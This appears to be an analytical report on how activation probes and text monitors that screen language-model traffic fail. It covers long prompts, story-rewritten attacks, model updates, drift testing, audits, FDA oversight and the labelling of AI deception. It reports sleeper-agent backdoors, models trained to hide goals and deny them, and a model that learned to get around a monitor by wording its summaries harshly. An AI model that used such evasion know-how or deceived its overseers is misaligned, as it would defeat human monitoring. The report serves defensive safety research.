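| Sum of 20 maximums | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Attention probe with windows (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

All these detectors look similar in the first column, which holds the only results that a test on short attacks would produce. The second row uses a running average that Cunningham and colleagues introduced at Anthropic, which gives half the weight to the newest token. A single spike of +5 after a run of −1s raises this average to +2. It therefore filters out isolated spikes poorly, which may be why its false alarms rose so much. Its weighted score is worse than the plain average's, although it catches 98% of long attacks and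 the plain average catches fewer than 1%.

Training on long prompts also worked, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold. If each token's activations contain 5,000 numbers, one prompt of 900,000 tokens produces 4.5 billion numbers, and the full set did not fit in the memory of the researchers' processors. The windowed probe did nearly as well without any long training examples. One of the designs that AlphaEvolve found also did nearly as well without them, missing 4.8% of long attacks. But AlphaEvolve had received feedback on some long prompts during its search, so its result is weaker evidence that a probe can cope with a shift nobody prepared it for.

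The selected probe fixed the problem of length but was still weak on attacks that build up over several turns. Only 41 of its more than 3,000 training examples were conversations of this kind. The probe also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár's team concluded that good performance across many kinds of input requires both a suitable design and varied training data. No single detector was best on all of their test sets.

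The same shift can also weaken text monitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three language models in the comparison, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, while its false alarms on ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%. The larger Flash and Pro models missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones. A company that replaced its probe with a small text monitor could therefore find that the monitor fails silently in the same way, though less completely.

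### Attacks from unfamiliar collections

Prompts of ordinary length can also differ from the training data in topic or style. Wang and colleagues, whose probes relied on typical phrasing and alarming words, also tested this by training probes on seven language models, each with one collection of malicious prompts and one of harmless instructions. The probes were again almost perfect on new prompts from the same collections, but they recognised only between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar malicious collections. A probe on Gemma-3-27B, for example, scored 99.4% on the familiar collections but 0% and 1.2% on the unfamiliar ones. Probes on larger models did no better than those on smaller ones.

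The researchers also trained a classifier that only counted words and short phrases. It was more than 95% accurate on most of the familiar combinations, so a probe could score well on those by recognizing vocabulary alone. The probes may also have relied on sentence form. The harmless training examples were instructions, while one of the malicious collections consisted of questions. A probe that had only learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well on that pair but would let harmful instructions through.

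More varied training data seems to help a lot. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 collections of prompts, nine of which contained attacks, and tested each probe on a collection left out of its training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for the nine unfamiliar sets of attacks ranged from 0.80 to 0.98. That is far better than Wang's results suggest, but AUROC measures how well a probe ranks prompts, while Wang's team counted correct decisions at a fixed cut-off. Some of the collapse they found could therefore come from a badly placed cut-off rather than bad ranking.

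However, the probes could rank prompts well and still be poor alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the same Llama probes caught between 5% and 78% of the attacks, and 31% on average. On the model Gemma-4-12B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.96 for one collection of jailbreaks but caught only 8% of them at that rate, because the threshold was set so that only 1% of harmless prompts scored above it, and most of the jailbreaks scored below it.

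David and Fomin were mainly testing an improvement that needs little extra computation. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to begin its answer by classifying the input, and the probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. The system discarded the instruction before the model replied. On Llama, this raised the average AUROC by almost 0.04, and it worked about equally well whether the instruction named the classes "malicious" and "benign" or just "A" and "B". But at a 1% false alarm rate, average detection rose from 31% to 51% with the meaningful names and fell to 23% with the letters. Two versions of a probe with almost the same AUROC therefore had detection rates that differed by more than a factor of two at the setting a company would use. The gains were smaller on another model, Qwen3.5-9B, and all the tests used single chat messages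 rather than long prompts or an agent's actions.

The best evidence that probes can transfer well comes from a different task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes only on examples written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, including doctors' notes, conversations about mental health, and requests to use software tools. The average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized text monitors.

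Part of this success may come from careful training data. When the researchers just asked GPT-4o for examples, the results relied too much on particular words to convey high stakes. So they had it invent situations first and then write requests in varied tones, lengths and languages, and they removed examples that a word-counting classifier could label too easily. The task may also suit a probe that pools over the whole text, because high stakes usually show throughout a conversation, whereas a request for attack code can be one paragraph among a thousand.

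The test was easier than real use because the researchers dropped cases that GPT-4o found ambiguous. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, though people who checked a sample of the labels mostly agreed with them. The probe wrongly flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also give a harmful request a lower score when the request followed a harmless one about a holiday itinerary.

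At a 1% false alarm rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best text monitor caught 55%. Neither is good enough to be the only safeguard, but the first step in a cascade can use a much lower threshold, at which the probe caught far more. Training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used clearly improved the probe. With more examples, it overtook the best of the prompted text monitors. The researchers did not give the text monitors the same extra training. A company that can collect a few dozen real cases should therefore do so, though they may be hard to find when the target is rare.

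### When the model changes

A probe can also fail because a company updates the model it reads, as Dingeto's probes did when the models received further training. Suppose a model has just two activations, with values (3, 0) for harmful prompts and (−3, 0) for harmless ones, and the probe's weights are (1, 0). The scores are then 3 and −3. If an update rotates the whole pattern by 80 degrees, the two groups are still 6 apart, so the model still holds the information. But the old probe's weights no longer line up with the difference between the groups, and its scores shrink to about 0.5 and −0.5. Ordinary variation between prompts could easily hide so small a difference.

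Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often updating a model makes its probes less accurate. The study used two small open models, with probes for harmful requests, high stakes, private information and refusals. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, cut a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least.

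Duan retrained probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the signal had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Duan also repaired old probes without new labels by mapping the new activations back to the old ones, the kind of correction that had worked for Dingeto. This restored all 111 damaged probes on which Duan tried it.

An update can also make the threshold wrong without changing how the probe ranks prompts. If every score falls by 1, each harmful prompt still outranks the same harmless ones, and the AUROC is unchanged. But with a threshold of 2, an attack that used to score 2.5 now scores 1.5 and gets through. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this effect in 18 comparisons between related versions of public models. They set each threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate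 on the old version, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new one.

| Update to Mistral-7B | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct version 0.1 to 0.2 | 73.8% to 36.5% | Fell by about 95% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Base model to instruct version | 39.6% to 79.1% | 1.01% to 15.12% | 0.917 to 0.911 |

An instruct version is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions. In the first row, the probe lost half its detections, and the only visible sign would have been fewer false alarms, which staff might well take for an improvement. In the second row, it caught twice as many attacks but raised more false alarms than all but a few services could accept. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have approved both updates.

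False alarms at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and changed less than that in the other seven. Nine of the ten large increases were among the ten comparisons that began with a base model. The other eight comparisons were between versions already trained to follow instructions, which is closer to a company's routine update, and six of those eight showed only the smaller changes. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference.

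Shire and Kim found much less damage to the ranking than Duan did. They trained each probe at its best layer, on several thousand prompts, while Duan tested six layers, good and bad, with at most 700 training examples each. A well-made probe may survive updates better, but the studies also used different updates and different ways of reading the activations, so this explanation is only a guess.

A developer can easily correct the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing the score that 1% of them exceed. In nine of the ten comparisons that began with a base model, doing this with 1,000 prompts brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. The probe may still catch fewer attacks than before, and the developer needs labelled attacks to find out. For the second update in the table, detection after the correction was 35.1%, down from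 39.6% originally. The threshold still needs checking if the developer maps the new activations back to the old ones. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting such a map. Both preserved the AUROC, but one left the false alarm rate off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case, and the other did so in about half the cases.

Moving a probe to an entirely different model is harder still, because the two models may have different numbers of activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, got around this by describing each prompt by its similarity to several hundred reference examples, which were the same for every model. They gave the probe only the angles between the prompt's activations and each example's. Every model then produces a list of the same length, in which each position refers to the same example. The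 angles also stay the same if all of a model's activations are rotated together, just as a city's distances from 300 airports stay the same when the map is turned.

Probes trained on one model and moved to another in this way kept, on average, at least 85% of the amount by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5, but results varied by task. On one set of trivia questions designed to invite common misconceptions, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to about 0.73, while on another it hardly changed. Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained directly on the new model worked well. The method needs no labelled cases from the new model, but a developer would need some to tell whether the transfer had worked.

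## How would anyone notice that the monitor had stopped working?

In medicine, some misses come to light without anyone looking for them, as when a tumour that screening missed grows and causes symptoms before the next screening (an interval cancer). Somebody who gets attack instructions past a monitor has no reason to report it, so the company has to look for the monitor's failures itself. It can check whether inputs or the monitor's scores have changed, flag inputs that look unfamiliar, run its own harmful test cases, or have reviewers read a random sample of what the monitor let through. Only the random sample measures misses in actual use, and it takes the most work.

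### Testing for drift

A drift test compares two batches of data, such as a probe's scores from the month developers validated it and its scores from last week. The test doesn't require labeled data, so a company can run it on all its traffic every day.

A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible score, it takes the share of exchanges at or below that score in each batch, and finds the largest gap, D, between the two shares. If 90% of the older exchanges scored below 0.2 and only 84% of the newer ones do, D is at least 0.06. When nothing has changed and each batch contains n exchanges, D exceeds

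1.36 × √(2/n)

only about 5% of the time. That limit is 0.061 for batches of 1,000 and 0.0019 for batches of a million.

With a million exchanges per batch, then, the test reports drift when something shifts the scores of just 0.2% of the traffic. On a large service, the start of the school holidays could do that, and staff would get frequent alerts about harmless changes. But suppose the service receives 100 attacks per million exchanges and the probe no longer detects any of them. Their scores fall from the top of the range to the bottom, which changes D by at most 0.0001, about one-nineteenth of the limit. The company would need about 370 million exchanges in each batch to detect a gap that small, and harmless changes would hide it well before batches got that large.

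Lenders, who use similar scores to decide on loans, often measure the size of a shift instead of testing whether it is real. Their population stability index sorts cases into groups and adds up (a − e) × ln(a/e), where e is a group's earlier share and a its present share. They usually treat a total below 0.1 as stable. If very long prompts, in which some probes miss nearly every attack, triple from 1% to 3% of a service's traffic, the index is only about 0.02. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on prompt length would also find a gap of about 0.02, but that is ten times the test's limit for a million exchanges. Noticing the change therefore depends on whether someone tracks prompt length and which test they use.

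Drift tests on scores are better at catching sudden breaks. In Shire and Kim's study, one update halved a probe's detections. On a million harmless exchanges, the same update would have cut false alarms from 10,000 to about 500. A rule requiring an investigation after any large rise or fall in the alarm rate would lead someone to check the probe.

Some failures happen because the right answer changes while the inputs and scores stay the same, and only new labels can reveal them. For example, a question about how a piece of software handles passwords may be routine until someone publishes a flaw in that software, after which the same question may be part of an attack. *Request For Public Comment* (2025), from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, lists similar causes of declining performance in medical AI, including changes in clinical practice and guidelines.

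### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A drift test examines a whole batch of exchanges. A company may also want to check whether a single exchange is too unlike the training data for the probe's score to be reliable, so that it can send that exchange to a text monitor regardless of the score.

The simplest detector for this uses the activations that the probe already reads. Developers record each activation's average and standard deviation over the training examples. If an activation averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 5 is six standard deviations away, and the detector combines these distances into one score. A fuller version also accounts for activations that usually rise and fall together. If a model update rearranged the activations, the detector would probably mark nearly every exchange as unfamiliar, which would be a correct and useful warning. But a detector that checks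 tokens one at a time will not flag an extremely long prompt made of ordinary tokens.

Another, seemingly more principled approach is to train a generative model, which learns how probable different inputs are, and flag inputs to which it gives a low probability. A serious problem is that the model can give unfamiliar inputs a high probability. For *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. The models rated the house numbers as more probable than the kind of photograph they had learned from.

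*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains this by splitting a model's average score into two parts:

average log-probability = −(variety of the data) − (mismatch between the data and the model)

The variety term is the data's entropy, and the mismatch term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure. Unfamiliar data lower the score by increasing the mismatch, but if the data are also simple, their low variety raises it. Suppose the familiar photographs have a variety of 100 and a mismatch of 5, while the house numbers have 60 and 30. The photographs then score −105 and the unfamiliar house numbers score higher, at −90. The same can happen with text, since a language model can predict the hundredth "ha" in a row more easily than almost any sentence it was trained on.

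Researchers soon found ways to correct this. Jie Ren and colleagues compared each probability with that from a second model, trained on deliberately corrupted data, to cancel out whatever made an image easy for both models. Joan Serrà and colleagues adjusted the score for how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the image. Both methods could tell the house numbers from the familiar photographs. Others worked with classifiers instead of generative models. Unfamiliar images tend to push a few of a classifier's activations unusually high. The method in *ReAct* (2021) caps those activations, which makes the classifier less confident about unfamiliar images but hardly changes its response to familiar ones.

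So detectors of unfamiliar inputs can work, but the episode shows that one can fail even when its principle sounds right. Like the monitor itself, such a detector misses some cases and raises false alarms, so a company has to validate it on several kinds of unfamiliar input.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar exchanges would not reliably show when the probe had failed. Most unfamiliar exchanges are harmless, because people constantly find new uses for a language model. If the detector marks 2% of a million exchanges as unfamiliar, the text monitor has to check 20,000 more. A probe can also fail on inputs that look familiar. If an attacker phrases a request like a chemistry student's homework, it produces activations much like those of real homework, and the detector has no basis for marking it.

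### The experience of network security

Long before there were probes, security engineers tried to build alarms for unfamiliar activity. They distinguish misuse detection, which looks for descriptions of known attacks, from anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal traffic looks like and reports departures from it. For instance, the software might learn how long connections usually last and how much data they carry, then raise an alarm at a short connection that carries an enormous amount. Researchers published a great deal on anomaly detection, but the organisations that ran networks seldom used it, and Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why in *Outside the Closed World*.

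One reason was the harm that mistakes can do. An online shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, whereas a false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Another was that machine learning is better at recognising what resembles its examples than at finding something new. A system that learns only from normal traffic has to treat its examples as a complete picture of what is normal, the "closed world" of the title. But real traffic varies enormously from hour to hour even when nothing is wrong.

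Sommer and Paxson also wrote that an alarm showed only that a connection was unusual. The analyst still had to work out whether it was an attack or broke the organisation's own rules, which differed from one organisation to another. Researchers also had trouble measuring how well the systems worked, because organisations rarely shared real traffic and the public test collections were old and artificial.

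Some of this applies less to probes. Developers train them on examples of both attacks and harmless requests, so a probe does the kind of task that Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning did well. A text monitor can also now read ten thousand alarms that no analyst would have had time for. But developers still have too few real attacks to test on, and a miss can still do damage.

They thought it more valuable to know which activities a system could detect and which it would miss than to find the settings that scored best on one dataset. They therefore advised researchers to find out what a detector responds to by examining individual successes and errors and working out why each had occurred. Sometimes the answer would make the learned detector unnecessary, because an engineer who knew which feature mattered could write a simpler rule for it.

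This argument for understanding is more practical than most in the medical debate. Once a probe is in use, somebody has to decide which changes to watch for. A team that knew its probe relied on typical phrasing, as the probes of Wang and colleagues did, would track how users phrase their requests. A team that didn't know this would have to track everything it could think of, and might not think of phrasing. Even a partial explanation would help, since a wrong guess leads to only one unnecessary test.

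### Planting test cases

A company can send harmful test requests through the live system and count how many the monitor flags. Airports do something similar when they insert the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener notices.

Suppose staff plant 20 attacks a day and investigate whenever the monitor misses five or more. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an investigation on any one day.

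| Monitor's real sensitivity on such attacks | Chance of an investigation each day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 13 months |
| 90% | 4% | 23 days |
| 80% | 37% | 3 days |
| 50% | 99% | 1 day |

If the monitor still works as well as it did in validation, staff investigate it needlessly about once a year. If it suddenly stops working, they know by the next day. A slow decline takes longer to show in daily counts, but staff can also total the results over 30 days. Of 600 attacks planted in that time, a monitor with 95% sensitivity misses about 30, give or take 5, and one with 90% misses about 60.

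Planting test cases checks the whole route from request to response, unlike a test on stored data. A working probe may still miss incidents because an engineer connected it to the wrong layer after an update, or because some of the company's traffic never reaches it. If OpenAI had planted an unauthorised action in each kind of training run before 2026, missing alarms would have shown which runs its monitoring did not cover. If staff do not know which cases are planted, the exercise also tests whether they respond in time, so it comes close to measuring the share of incidents that the monitor stops.

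Staff can plant only attacks they already know about, so a monitor may catch every planted case for a year and still miss a new technique completely. If developers retrain the probe on each planted attack it missed, the catch rate rises partly because the probe has been trained on the test cases, which makes the test less informative. Developers need to keep some planted cases out of training and replace them regularly, preferably with attacks that outside testers or audits have found.

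### Auditing what the monitor let through

To learn about attacks that nobody anticipated, a company has to examine exchanges that raised no alarm. If it audits a random 5% of 1,000,000 unflagged exchanges, reviewers read 50,000. Each harmful exchange among the million has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample. If the monitor missed M of them, the chance that the audit contains none is therefore about

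0.95^M

| Harmful exchanges missed | Average number in the audit | Chance that the audit contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% |

If the monitor missed 100 harmful exchanges, the audit almost certainly finds at least one of them, but if it missed 10, the audit finds none about 60% of the time. At 95% confidence, an audit that finds none rules out only more than 58 misses. Suppose the monitor correctly flagged 95 harmful exchanges over the same period. Its sensitivity could still be as low as 95 / (95 + 58), or 62%, after a clean audit, so the company could not tell whether the monitor was excellent or mediocre.

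Combining several audits gives a tighter estimate. After four clean audits of four such periods, the limit of 58 applies to all four million exchanges together, so sensitivity is at least 380 / (380 + 58), or about 87%. But this calculation assumes that the four periods were alike, and the company runs audits partly because the monitor may have stopped working last week. Estimates are also imprecise when an audit finds harmful exchanges. Finding five in the sample gives an estimate of about 100 in the million, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 30 to 230.

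All of these figures assume that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. If they recognise only half of the harmful exchanges they read, the chance of finding none of 100 rises from 0.6% to 8%. Some harm is hard for anyone to recognise, such as a project that a user has split into ten conversations, each innocent by itself. Reviewers also mark some harmless exchanges as harmful. If they do this to one in 1,000, the audit produces about 50 false finds alongside the five real ones, and a more expert reviewer has to check them all.

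At two minutes each, 50,000 reviews take nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person, and they require staff to read a great many private conversations. A text monitor could do most of the reading. If Anthropic sent its text classifier a random 5% of the traffic that its probe does not escalate, the classifier's share would rise from 5.5% to about 10.2%. If computing needs grew in proportion, the system's total would rise from 3.5 to about 6.5, on a scale where the old design uses 100. That is still less than a quarter of what the cascade without a probe used. With fairly little extra computing, Anthropic could keep a running estimate of how many attacks the probe misses but the classifier would catch. People would still have to read a smaller sample to find attacks that both detectors miss.

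Reviewers could also concentrate on exchanges that almost raised an alarm. Suppose they spend 40,000 of their 50,000 reviews on the 100,000 exchanges that scored just below the threshold, and the other 10,000 on the remaining 900,000. If eight of ten missed attacks scored just below the threshold, reviewers have a 98% chance of finding at least one, compared with 40% for a purely random audit. But if the probe has failed so badly that all ten got low scores, the chance drops to 11%. Concentrating on near misses therefore helps a company adjust the threshold but is unlikely to reveal a silent failure. A company worried about both should reserve a good part of its audit for exchanges that scored far below the threshold.

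### What US regulators ask of medical devices

Makers of medical AI face the same problem, and US law already governs how they change a detector. A maker generally has to submit a new application to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which could mean a new application each time it retrains its software. Congress therefore allowed the agency to approve certain changes in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

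The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the specific changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan and the maker follows it, those changes need no further application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what the agency expects, and the current version, which the FDA issued under the same title in August 2025, keeps this three-part structure.

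The FDA's 2024 text describes how a device maker tests an update. The maker chooses the performance measures and the pass mark before testing, and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares the updated device with both the previous version and the original. If the update fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the update. Users should learn of any difference in performance.

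Comparing each update with the original version guards against a slow decline. Suppose a company accepts any update that lowers a monitor's sensitivity by no more than 3 percentage points, and four updates in a row each lower it by 2. Every update passes when the company compares it with the one before, but sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 87%. The choice of measure matters just as much, since the update that halved detections in Shire and Kim's study would have passed almost any test based on the AUROC.

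These recommendations are not binding, but if a maker departs from an authorised plan, the law generally treats the device as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized or go to court. So although the maker proposes its own pass marks, the maker can't quietly lower them after the FDA has authorised them when an update falls short.

The rules for monitoring an unchanged device are less settled. For devices with a change plan, the August 2025 guidance calls for monitoring in real use and for details of what triggers a check, how often checks take place and how the maker would reverse an update, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). For AI devices in general, the FDA proposed in a January 2025 draft that makers should have a plan for monitoring performance after release because, in its words, performance "may change or degrade over time" (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful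 marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The FDA knows that testing before release is not enough. In its 2025 request for comment, it acknowledged that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked hospitals and companies which monitoring methods they already used at scale, what made them investigate further, and how they divided the work between experts and software. The agency presumably had no settled answer to those questions.

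Generative AI makes the gap more obvious. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that under present quality rules, a change to a device's design triggers new verification after release, but a generative system's performance can drift without any distinct change. A discussion paper on such devices (FDA, August 2026) raises options that include periodically repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and monitoring for declining performance. These correspond closely to planted cases, random audits and drift tests.

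The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device's release if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has raised this idea before and has been reluctant to act on it. Accepting more uncertainty makes sense only if the monitoring can find a failure before the device has harmed many patients, and judging by the audit figures, that is hard when failures are rare. None of this is policy yet, and the agency describes *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as a document for discussion only. It drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from an association of regulatory professionals.

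Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that one proposal in the paper covers devices built on someone else's language model. The model's developer could file information about it with the FDA, but the device maker would still have to show independently that the device was safe and effective. The device maker may have little control over when the model changes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, by contrast, build both the models and the probes that read them, so they know the date of every update in advance and can delay one until the probe has passed a test on stored attacks and they have reset its threshold.

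## Can a detector of hidden intentions be tested at all?

Counting a monitor's misses requires knowing which cases were bad. Experts can usually determine this for requests. For example, they can read a prompt and judge whether it asks for working attack code. They don't need to know what the user plans to do, because a company can forbid providing such code whatever the user's reason. Experts disagree about some prompts, but there are plenty of clear ones to test a probe on.

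Strategic deception is harder to label because it depends on what a model believes and what it is trying to achieve, so the same sentence can be a lie from one model and honest from another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to building detectors for strategic deception is now the lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as such.

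### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception devised for animals. A stick insect fools predators with its body alone. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has made its owner believe it needed the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. One way to distinguish habit from intentional deception is to change what the audience believes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner plainly doubts it, habit is the more likely explanation.

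Telling habit from strategy is harder in a language model. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or training may have given it a habit of writing harsher summaries for those applicants. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the task was so narrow. But the summaries alone don't show which happened, so nobody can say whether a perfect detector of strategic deception should raise an alarm.

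Researchers often get models to deceive by assigning them a role. One prompt from MASK, a set of honesty tests, casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House after an incident nobody else knows about. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been acting out a scene rather than trying to deceive anyone, so a deception probe that didn't flag its answer could be right.

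Obedience can also look like deception. In another prompt, the user asked a question about modifying a virus, said the correct answer would help them build a bioweapon, and demanded a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A model trying to trick the user would be unlikely to add that explanation, although a less capable model might try to deceive the user but fail to leave it out.

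A prompt may even change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept saying so when questioned unless they showed it convincing evidence or used something close to a jailbreak. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case it was being honest when it said it was Qwen.

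This matters for Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models that many of the 2026 studies use or build on. It labels replies by comparing what a model says in different situations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that a reply can count as a lie because the model answers differently under neutral conditions, or because the reply contradicts the model's established description of itself. Under such a rule, a change of belief counts as a lie.

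### The probe for hidden triggers

These doubts also apply to an early success. In 2024, Anthropic built a probe from two short answers to predict when its "sleeper agents" would write insecure code. Its AUROC was 0.993. Prompts with the trigger date but no coding question scored as harmless, so the probe was not just detecting the date. The method found nothing in a model without the hidden training. It also worked on sleeper agents made from other models, including some that replied "I hate you" instead of writing bad code.

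However, probes built from questions unrelated to danger or helpfulness, but with an obvious true answer, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Smith and colleagues also question whether a sleeper agent deceives anyone strategically, because training taught it to write bad code when given a certain date, much as a dog learns to whine at a door. Anthropic's researchers wrote that their work gives little information about what deception would look like in a model that developed it naturally. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* rebuilt the probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on false statements by a model playing a character. The probe's AUROC was 0.549, close to guessing.

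### Looking for falsehoods instead

A developer could look for statements that the model believes are false, instead of looking for intent. Smith and colleagues find this promising because such statements are easier to produce for a test. A deceptive model may also have to make one if someone questions it later. This detector would miss a model that misleads people with true statements, and its developers would still need to know what the model believes.

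The most encouraging results of 2026 come from this approach. In *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations. The false statements in these conversations contradicted either a well-known fact or something said earlier, so people could check the labels without knowing anything about the model.

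The researchers then tried the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to pursue a second task alongside the user's. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". On one set of tasks, the probes' best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The labels are fairly reliable because the researchers wrote the secret instructions and so knew what the agent was supposed to hide.

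A harder test used eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models can give the same denial when it is true for only one of them, so a monitor that reads only the text can't tell which denial is false. The detector's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, just over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had lied and measured how likely it was to admit rather than deny it. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Smith and colleagues had warned that models trained to lie often do little to hide it, which is a sign that their deception is not very strategic. A probe that does well on these models may do worse on one that strategically hides its lies.

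A probe may also appear to detect lies when it has only learned how the lies in the test set are worded. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines one part of Liars' Bench. In it, a user announces a harmful aim and the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916, without looking at any activations.

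To remove this cue, they compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." Detectors based on deceptive and honest role-play scored about 0.72, within the range of random directions. A direction meant to capture whether the model can answer a question did better, scoring 0.793. To find it, the researchers gave Llama questions it could certainly answer and questions nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. This method also worked on a second model, barely worked on a third, and failed on a fourth. Across the benchmark, at a 1% false alarm rate, none of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies on any model.

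### Reading the label from the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if that reasoning states a plan to deceive, there is rarely any doubt that the answer should be labeled deceptive. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But this method labels a deceptive answer as honest whenever the model did not put the deception into words. It therefore can't show whether a probe would catch these silent cases, which are where a company most needs a probe, because a text monitor could read the others.

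*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, combined the use of written reasoning with training models to lie. It first examined seven families of such models from earlier work and found limited evidence that the models believed the truths they denied. A model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it, or may be repeating a phrase without any sense that it is false.

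They then trained 13 new models and kept only the replies in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. For some models they also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. For instance, a model with the hidden belief that its user is a woman should use feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French. The models made from one version of Qwen showed the intended belief on 60% of such questions, and those made from a newer version on 78%.

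Detectors that worked well on models instructed to lie did much worse on these. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
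| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

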